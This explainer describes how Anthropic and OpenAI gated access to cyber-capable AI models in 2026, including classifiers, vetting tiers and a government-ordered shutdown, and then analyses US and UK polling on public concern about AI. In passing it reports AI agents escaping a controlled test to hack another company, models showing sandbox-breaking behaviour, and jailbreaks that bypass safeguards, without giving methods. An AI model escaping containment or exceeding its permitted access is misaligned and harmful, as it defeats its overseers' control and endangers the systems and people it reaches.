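# Public attention to AI risk and to AI companies' control of dangerous capabilities

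## What is gated access to dangerous AI, and what would public complacency about it mean?

Gated access means that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model lets only selected users use the model, or only those users reach its dangerous capabilities, which are things it can do that could cause large-scale harm. So far, the restrictions mostly cover finding and exploiting software flaws, and biological research that could help someone make a weapon. Since April 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both restricted access to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

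Few members of the public treat this as urgent, and people who do often call the rest complacent. Whether they are right depends on what the companies are holding back, which has changed several times in eight months, and on what they mean by "complacent".

### How a gate works

Developers gate access to dangerous capabilities because a defender and an attacker can make the same request. OpenAI gave the standard example when it launched its first pilot of trust-based access in February 2026. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code may own the code and want to patch it, or may be looking for a way in. Refusing every such request would leave defenders without help, and answering every one would also help attackers, so the developer looks at who is asking.

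The developer first has to find out what the model can do. Anthropic, for instance, tests how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities its models can rediscover. Mythos 5.2, the restricted model that Anthropic launched in November 2026, found 89.6%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to everyone, found 81.3% when the company switched its safeguards off. The gap is fairly small, at least on this test, which suggests that the difference between a model that needs restricted access and one that doesn't is partly a matter of degree.

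After testing a model, OpenAI compares the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Reaching a threshold obliges OpenAI to add safeguards but doesn't automatically restrict access to the model, and management chooses what to gate. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly, with much stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview*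 (2026). It kept the strongest cyber tools for approved users and admitted that this would also get in the way of some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Anthropic vets organisations under the rules in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An organisation applies once, identifying itself and the person applying, describing its security work and attesting to its own security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It may reject an applicant because the work isn't defensive, because it can't confirm who the applicant is, or because a government could compel the applicant to hand over its access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic can revoke approval, and by default it keeps data on approved users'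 activity with the model so that it can look for misuse.

Everyone else may get a guarded version. Anthropic's public Fable models and its restricted Mythos models are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published at the launch in June, when a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests too, and estimated that they would flag something in fewer than 5% of sessions. Selected users therefore get mostly the same model as the public, with some of the classifiers turned off. OpenAI similarly makes its ordinary models refuse less for approved users, but it also trains separate models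 for security work.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos

The idea of withholding a model is older than the gated access of 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news copy, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for disinformation, spam and impersonation. It published a small version immediately, larger ones over the following months and the full model that November. Apart from a few research partners, everyone had to wait, and everyone eventually got the same model. The gated access of 2026 instead admits some people and excludes others, and nothing in its design requires that to end.

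Dangerous cyber capability had begun to appear before April, in models that OpenAI and Anthropic sold openly. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as high-capability for cybersecurity in February, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released the same week, could find previously unknown vulnerabilities in working software.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it publicly. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted the company's reasons that day. Anthropic said the model had discovered serious software flaws by the thousand, that none of the major operating systems or browsers had escaped, and that such abilities would soon spread to less careful actors. So that software makers had time to prepare, it shared the model with the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. Anthropic's *Claude Project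 Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic put up $100 million in usage credits.

OpenAI followed a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of its existing model that it had trained to refuse less. The variant could reverse-engineer compiled software without the source code. OpenAI started with vetted security firms, organisations and researchers, but its emphasis differed from Anthropic's. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised to extend OpenAI's wider programme to thousands of individual defenders, and said it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." OpenAI preferred identity checks and objective criteria, automated over time, though it still writes those criteria itself.

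Access changed most in June. On the 2nd, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its roughly 50 initial partners. It said it couldn't yet release Mythos-level abilities to everyone because, to its knowledge, no developer had built strong enough safeguards. On the 9th it launched Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that it now called robust enough. Anthropic credited months of work and outside testing, but someone who had read only the earlier post would have had trouble guessing that release was a week away. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also remarked on the speed, noting that the company had gone from a handful of users to a public version in less than three months.

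On 12 June, the US Commerce Department then used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic, which is an interested party, said it tested the technique and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws without it. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks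 more innocent requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

OpenAI faced something similar but milder when two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Customers had to get government clearance first, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The limits ended in early July, but the two sides still disagreed about what had happened. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration had approved anything, saying OpenAI needed no permission.

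### Who has access in December 2026

Both companies now run standing programmes with several levels. The table draws on the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* and the help page for Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products.

| Level | Who can get it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: public | Ordinary customers | Fable 5.2, with classifiers that divert risky requests |
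| Anthropic: Defense Access | Vetted organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Mythos models, for defensive work |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Vetted organisations only | Mythos models, at a higher level of access |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that pass an in-depth review, and existing Glasswing members | Mythos models, at the highest level |
| OpenAI: standard | Ordinary customers | GPT-6.2 Astra with full safeguards |
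| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, though not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations only | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | OpenAI's newest specialised cyber model |

There are other routes to access. Biologists can apply to Anthropic through a separate programme for the life sciences. Companies on its Claude Enterprise plan can use a scanning product to run Mythos 5.2 on their own code without joining the verification programme. Since 30 November, verified security teams in the American public sector have been able to use the model on Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

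Anthropic and OpenAI mainly decide who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this arrangement as a new centre of power in cybersecurity. One of OpenAI's criteria is how much an applicant could strengthen security in general, which is hard to score objectively and hard to reconcile with what the company wrote in April. The US government also has a role. It works with Anthropic on reviews for Specialized Access, and Anthropic has promised to let it test major new models before broad release. In June the government also showed that it can shut a model down within days of launch.

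In April it was accurate to say that a company had built a model too dangerous to release and had given it to a few dozen organisations. By December anyone could pay to use the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, without its riskiest uses, and a growing class of vetted users could do more with it. Someone unconcerned by the December arrangement is therefore accepting something milder than the April one, or at least different, and the charge that the public is complacent has to take that into account.

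### Five things that "the public doesn't care" can mean

The simplest possibility is that people aren't aware of gated access, meaning they haven't heard of it. Awareness can also be partial. For example, someone may know that AI can help hackers but not that companies restrict models for that reason.

Concern, by contrast, means saying, when asked, that an issue is worrying. The question itself brings up the issue, so many people can report concern even if they never think about it between surveys. Concern therefore doesn't measure salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks against other issues. Pollsters usually measure salience with the most-important-problem question, which asks people to name the country's most important problem without offering them a list.

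People can also fail to act. They could write to a representative, let the issue influence their vote, join a campaign or switch products, but most people do none of these about most of the things that worry them.

Finally, people may have considered gated access and accepted it. Someone who understands how it works and thinks it's a sensible compromise will tell a pollster that she isn't worried, so poll results don't distinguish her from someone who has never thought about it.

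Suppose an interviewer calls Marion, an invented survey respondent, and asks her to name the country's most important problem. She says the cost of health insurance; AI doesn't cross her mind. When asked how worried she is about criminals using AI to break into hospitals and banks, she says she is very worried, and she means it. But she has never done anything about AI risk and can't think what she would do. She also hasn't heard that some AI companies let only approved users have their strongest hacking tools. When the interviewer tells her about this and asks whether it is acceptable for the companies to choose who gets access, she says, "I suppose so." It would be a mistake to record that as acceptance, because she has only just learned of the practice and hasn't weighed it.

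So Marion is worried, but she fails every other test. One newspaper could report from her interview that the public is alarmed about AI, and another that the public is oblivious, without either misreporting her.

Her worry is about what hackers might do with a capable model. If she learned about gated access, she might well approve, and even want fewer people to have access. Someone who worries about the companies' control would instead want wider access, or a public body to decide who gets it. A survey that counts both as "concerned about AI" groups together people who disagree about gated access, so its results are almost no guide to public opinion on it.

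### When "complacent" would be a fair word

Complacency is low concern or low salience for a risk that deserves more. Whether a risk deserves more is a judgement that polls can't settle. Anyone who calls the public complacent has to show that attention to the right thing is low on the right measure, and then argue that it should be higher. Marion, for example, isn't complacent about hackers if the measure is concern, but she may be if it is salience.

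Part of that argument depends on the size of the risk. Anthropic estimated in June that a major attack on most of its Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, so as early as December 2026, perhaps without safeguards. Readers who think such warnings are marketing will discount them. Readers who accept them still have to weigh them against what gated access has achieved. The early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the beginning of June, and a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. The argument also requires that the risk deserve more attention than the issues it would displace. Marion can give only one answer to the most-important-problem question, and health insurance is a reasonable one.

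Calling the public complacent also assumes that its attention would do some good. Hardly anyone follows aircraft certification, and nobody calls passengers complacent for that, because they have reason to trust the system. The events of June can support either side. The government acted three days after the launch of Fable 5, based on a report by Amazon researchers, so a general outcry doesn't seem to have been necessary. But it acted through a letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no details, and Anthropic has asked for a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Legislatures write that kind of rule, and they are more likely to do so when voters raise the issue. Public attention would probably help more with passing such a law than with any single decision about one model.

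People are also complacent only if they had a fair chance to learn about gated access. Someone who has never heard of it is uninformed, and it is unfair to call her complacent unless she dismissed information that was available to her.

Informed acceptance is the hardest case to call complacency. Suppose someone knows that Fable diverts risky requests, that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks the whole range of forbidden abilities), and that access has widened steadily since April. She concludes that the companies are managing tolerably well. She could be wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a short testing period, and Anthropic thinks it likely that someone will eventually find one. But being wrong about a risk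 is different from being complacent about it. To show that she was complacent, a critic would have to show that she had access to this contrary evidence and didn't bother with it.

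## Are people really unworried about AI?

Pollsters ask about concern far more often than about awareness or salience, so concern is the easiest part of the charge of public complacency to check. The charge looks wrong on this measure, at least in the United States. Five national polls in September and October 2026 asked about harm from AI, and on most of these questions the worried outnumbered the unworried by a wide margin.

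YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over the four days to 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society. A few days later, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development, and 64% thought it was too fast, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

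Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The pollsters questioned 1,202 people, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's report *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

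ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos ran the largest of the five polls, surveying 2,545 adults on 9–13 October. They asked how big a risk each of several possible consequences of AI's growth was. The largest share, 73%, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC's report as carried by The Pulse of NH. Job losses (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%) came next, and human extinction came last, at 33%.

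Most Americans rate "AI hacking secure computer systems" as a high risk, and Anthropic and OpenAI give the same harm as their main reason for restricting access to models. The match isn't exact, because the phrase could mean criminals using a model or a model acting by itself, and restricting access mostly defends against criminals. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned respondents more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, but the question wasn't about hacking in particular.

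All these polls were taken during an unusual run of AI news, so some of the worry may have been a reaction to the headlines. OpenAI had revealed over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the same company, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Major AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, and 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed that news.

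But much of this concern already existed. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In late June, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

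### How much depends on the wording

Americans' answers about whether AI might end humanity vary enormously with the question. Besides the ABC and Quinnipiac polls, there are at least four others to compare:

- A YouGov poll for Yahoo asked people how likely various statements about AI were to come true, as Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) described.
- The research firm Public First offered a graded scale of risk in a poll for Politico, which The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) broke down by vote.
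- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, gave results from a survey of registered voters for the magazine The Argument.
- YouGov asked about the end of the human race without mentioning AI in the question.

| What the pollsters asked about | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | 27% |
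| "High risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026, 2,545 adults | 33% |
| Concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026, 2,177 adult citizens | 41% |
| "AI will destroy humanity" is somewhat or very likely | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025, 1,770 adults | 53% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico/Public First, September 2026, 2,064 adults | 63% |
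| AI is likely to become so advanced that humans can't control it | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025, 1,770 adults | 63% |
| Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Quinnipiac, September 2026, 1,202 adults | 73% |

The polls span a year, so wording doesn't explain every difference between them. But Quinnipiac published its 73% figure only about two weeks before ABC and its partners got 33%, and it's unlikely that half of the people who were worried stopped worrying in that time.

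Suppose that Marion, the invented respondent who worried about hackers, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in twenty. She would tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because that is a dreadful chance of losing everyone. She would tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely. Asked whether the risk is high, she could say yes or no, depending on whether she was thinking of the odds or the stakes. All these answers fit the same belief, so neither 33% nor 73% is the true level of concern. The Quinnipiac figure is closer to the share of people who take the possibility seriously, and The Argument's 27% is closer to the share who expect it to happen. Hardly any of that 27% rank AI among their top issues.

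YouGov's question about "a technology" is a good check on how much mentioning AI affects people's answers. Anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will, so the broader question should get at least as many worried answers. It got far fewer than Quinnipiac's. Part of the gap probably comes from the phrasing, since "will cause" is a stronger claim than "could potentially", and part from the warnings in September. But some people may worry about AI only once an interviewer has mentioned it.

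When a poll uses a graded scale, the result also depends on which answers a journalist counts as seeing a risk. In the Politico poll, 17% said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 20% saw a significant risk and another 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is correct only if the moderate group is counted, since the other two add up to 37%.

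The Yahoo poll shows a different problem. 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample called both statements likely. A careful person could do that, since "somewhat likely" is vague enough to cover two rival outcomes. A simpler explanation is that many people haven't thought much about the subject and tend to agree with whatever the pollster says. If so, polls that present one alarming statement at a time will overstate concern, and it is more reliable to make people choose between alternatives.

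It also matters whether polls let people say they don't know. Ipsos ran two of the autumn polls about three weeks apart. In the Reuters poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% said a positive one, and the other half weren't sure or didn't answer. In the ABC and Post poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, which leaves almost nobody undecided. The questions and samples differed a little, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people without a firm opinion lean towards "good" when they have to pick. The public is therefore less hostile to AI than the Reuters ratio of more than three to one implies, and less settled in its views than the ABC numbers imply.

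The results on pace are much steadier. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, even with a "not sure" option that 16% chose. In AP-NORC's September poll, nearly everyone gave an opinion, but the figure was almost the same, at 64%. More people instead called the pace about right (27%, against Pew's 19%) or too slow (8%, against 2%). YouGov (2026) got 71% on a similar question in early May. The share who say AI is advancing too quickly is probably the best single measure of American unease about AI, though someone can dislike the speed of a technology without thinking it dangerous.

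News organisations, universities and Pew paid for most of these polls. Campaign groups also commission polls, and they have reasons to choose questions that help their case and to publish only the results they like. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. Even without that survey, polls by Pew, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac show widespread concern.

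### Differences by party

Democrats worry more than Republicans on nearly every question, but the size of the gap varies a lot.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026) | 71% | 66% |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% |
| AI is bad for society (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026) | 63% | 47% |
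| High risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions (same poll) | 68% | 55% |
| High risk of greater economic inequality (same poll) | 66% | 36% |
| High risk of human extinction (same poll) | 40% | 24% |

The parties differ most over inequality, which they argued about long before AI. YouGov found the same pattern when it asked about technology in general, with 75% of Democrats but only 39% of Republicans concerned about its effect on the environment. The parties are closer on dangers that have no such history, and majorities of both rate hacking as "high risk". In the Politico poll, which sorted people by their 2024 vote, 17% on each side thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. "Significant risk" was the only answer that the left chose much more often, by 26% to 17%.

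These differences are modest by the standards of American politics. CBS News noted that views on AI don't closely follow partisanship. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the relative lack of polarisation "particularly striking" when the parties disagree about almost everything else.

That may not last. The gap on pace was 5 points in late May and 22 points in September. Those figures come from different pollsters who asked different questions, so they don't prove that the parties have moved apart. But President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax and opposes slowing its development, and some Republicans are likely to follow him. The gap can also change direction. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expressed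 confidence in AI to act in the public interest.

### Differences by age

Most adults under 30 are now more concerned than excited about AI, although people often assume that the young are relaxed about it because they use it so much. Pew found that 55% were more concerned than excited in June 2026, the first majority in this age group, up from 31% in 2021. The share is now a little higher than among people aged 30 to 49 (51%) and 50 to 64 (47%), and a little lower than among those 65 and over (59%).

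Whether the young or the old are more worried depends on the question. ABC and its partners found that 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 also showed more concern than people over 60, according to an AP story carried by Boston 25 News. But in YouGov's late May poll, 28% of people under 45 were content with the pace of AI, against 18% of older people. Pew's oldest group was the most concerned, but Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and only 4% of that group were mainly excited. Older people may have scored high partly because AI offers them little they want, rather than because they see more danger in it.

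Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people much either. Rutgers found in August 2026 that half of Americans said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users.

### How Britain compares

Concern about AI is similarly common in Britain and the United States. In December 2025 YouGov polled 1,287 British adults and found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Nine months later, Quinnipiac asked Americans a similar question and 73% were concerned. More Americans were very concerned, at 38% compared with 29% of Britons. The September warnings came between the two polls, which may explain that difference.

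Opinium surveyed the British public for King's College London (2026) in April and found more negative than positive views of AI, but many people were unsure. Parents were much more likely to be worried than excited. In YouGov's poll, only 8% of Britons said they would trust AI with every task.

Two rich, English-speaking countries with similar news about AI are a narrow base for claims about "the public". Their agreement is not evidence about opinion in countries such as India or Brazil, where people may have quite different hopes for the technology.

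### How many people are unconcerned?

A minority of people say they are unconcerned about AI risk. A quarter of Americans told Quinnipiac that they weren't concerned about AI threatening human survival, and only 11% weren't concerned at all. In Britain, 20% were unconcerned. YouGov found slightly more people unconcerned (45%) than concerned (41%) when it asked about "a technology", the only one of these questions that didn't name AI.

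But not everyone in the concerned majority is alarmed. About half of the 73% who were concerned in the Quinnipiac poll were only "somewhat" concerned. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose as many words as they liked, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Many people who think AI is bad for society also don't think it's bad for them. In the ABC poll, 57% called it bad for society, but respondents split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

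Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people. Like Marion, he saw nothing he could do about where AI was going.

Most people want caution on AI, but few want to end it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, and another 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, largely because most thought the United States had to compete with China and hoped for medical breakthroughs. The two results are compatible, since a conditional halt is easier to support than a permanent one. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be a good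 thing and 13% said it would be bad. The remaining third weren't sure or didn't answer.

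## How high does AI rank among the problems people want solved?

Almost no Americans name AI when they have to think of a problem themselves. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* reports that in September 2026, 1% gave an answer in the category "advancement of computers/technology", while 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named the cost of living.

These figures come from the most-important-problem question. When Gallup (2026) put it to 1,200 adults by telephone in July, fewer than six gave an answer about technology. In a sample that size, 1% is about a dozen people. Gallup asks for one problem but also counts any others people mention, so someone who said health insurance could have added AI, and the answers usually add up to more than 130%.

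The share of Americans naming technology didn't rise above 1% in any month from November 2025, when an earlier table from Gallup (2026) begins, to September 2026. That period includes the launch of Mythos Preview and the shutdown of Fable 5 in June. The share naming the cost of living rose from 11% to 16% between July and August. Answers can also shift sharply when people are alarmed. A month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans named terrorism, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026), and in February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% named an economic problem.

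Other open-ended questions give similar results. In July, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) lists every answer that reached 4%, led by the cost of living at 15%, and AI isn't among them. The sample included 2,779 registered voters, according to Financial Express' *US midterms 2026* (2026), so AI's absence isn't due to a small sample. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026), from February, has a category for Jeffrey Epstein (2%) but none for AI.

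People don't name AI much even when they can list several problems. For *2026: The Public's Priorities and Expectations* (2025), AP-NORC asked 1,146 adults to list up to five problems for the government to work on. AI didn't make the top ten, where taxes came last at 13%. The poll was taken in December 2025, before most of 2026's AI news.

Nearly all of this evidence is American. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) covers 107 countries and areas, and the top priorities it reports are the economy, work, governance and safety.

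### Where an answer about AI ends up

Pollsters sort open-ended answers into categories before counting them, and this sorting could hide some concern about AI. AP-NORC uses a program called Canvs AI to assign a code to each answer. A human coder checks the codes, and the pollsters then merge them into broader topics.

A problem's rank can depend a lot on how answers are divided into categories. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the share of people naming inflation fell from 29% to 17% in AP-NORC's polls, while the share naming the cost of living or their personal finances rose from 8% to 18%. Most of that shift is probably people describing the same worry in different words.

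Gallup has no category for AI. The answer "AI is taking all the jobs" could reasonably go under technology or unemployment. "Tech billionaires are getting all the money" would probably count as the gap between rich and poor, and "AI hackers" might count as national security.

Even if everyone whose answer Gallup filed in September under unemployment, wages, the gap between rich and poor, national security or "other non-economic" was really talking about AI, adding them to the technology category would bring it to only about 11%. That would put AI roughly level with immigration and far behind the government, at 30%. The assumption is far too generous, so 11% is a rough ceiling.

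More of the concern may be missed because some people who worry about AI don't mention it in their answers. A woman who fears that her son will lose his job to AI may say "the economy", and coders can't tell that she meant AI. There are probably many people like her. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that half of the 5,062 adults in a survey that ended on 4 October were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. Gallup's 1% is a fair measure of how many people name AI as a problem in its own right, but it misses people who think of AI as one part of a larger economic problem.

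### What happens when the pollster supplies a list

AI does much better on a closed question, where the pollster lists the issues and people rate each one. In October, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). That put it 11th of 16 issues, just behind abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%) and far behind the economy (84%).

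The jump from 1% to 44% is mostly due to the format. Voters can rate one issue highly without rating another lower. Pew's 16 percentages add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. AI's 44% was a little below the average of about 51% per issue. The item was also worded only as "artificial intelligence", so people who care about jobs, data centres or chatbots could have rated it highly, as well as those who fear dangerous capabilities.

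Many other problems show a similar gap between the two kinds of question. Pew Research Center's *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026) reports an April survey that asked whether various things were a very big problem for the country. The table compares its results with Gallup's from the same month. The AI row instead compares Gallup's September figure with the Pew survey that ended on 4 October, which used the wording "very concerned".

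| Problem | Rated it highly (Pew) | Named it unprompted (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability of health care | 73% | 3% |
| Inflation | 66% | 11% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Unemployment | 36% | 2% |
| AI's role in the economy | 50% | 1% |

AI looks a lot like the budget deficit, although the categories don't match perfectly. Many people agree that it's serious, but hardly anyone brings it up. If Gallup's 1% proved that the public is complacent about AI, the same reasoning would prove complacency about the deficit and about health care, which few people would call a neglected issue.

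Blue Rose Research, a firm that does polling for Democrats, surveyed 8,559 people on 22–25 January 2026. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue (Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*). It ranked above guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

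Some of the ranking is probably out of date. Pew found that the share of adults who were very concerned about petrol and energy prices rose from 43% in January, before the war with Iran, to 74% by October. The ranking also came more than two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it can't show whether gated access made AI more of a priority.

The technology think tank ITIF objected to the whole report in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), calling it a Democratic messaging document and pointing out that the report's last slide identifies which messages about AI win support for Democrats. This is a good reason to distrust the report's framing, and perhaps some of its more loaded questions, but a weaker reason to distrust the ranking, since a firm promoting AI as a winning issue gains little from placing it 29th.

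### AI in the 2026 midterms

The congressional elections on 3 November were a practical test of how much AI mattered to voters. Before the vote, some polls suggested it was a major issue. Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails on AI development, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But the question specified only the candidate's position on AI, while voters in an election may also have to weigh other policies, such as health care, on which they prefer the opponent.

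AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults on 8–12 October which issues were among the most important to their vote. Of these, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). AP-NORC also found that about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be one of the next Congress's highest priorities (Boston 25 News, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). About as many wanted this for investigating the Trump administration, and twice as many wanted it for lowering the cost of living. So most voters like the idea of stricter rules, but many would let Congress act on other issues first.

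Democratic and Republican voters also differ more on AI's importance than on some of their worries about it. In Pew's October survey, 54% of voters backing Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. AI ranked ninth among issues for the Democratic group and 12th for the Republican group.

When CBS News asked voters leaving the polls to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News (2026)). In a separate Associated Press survey of voters, about four in ten picked the economy and three in ten picked democracy, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump*. That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined.

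More than half of voters called data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models, a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Roughly nine in ten said the same about government corruption. Gallup asked a stricter question in October, when it surveyed 1,057 registered voters on which of 11 topics were extremely important to their vote. Data-centre construction got 30%, one point more than climate change, which came last, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

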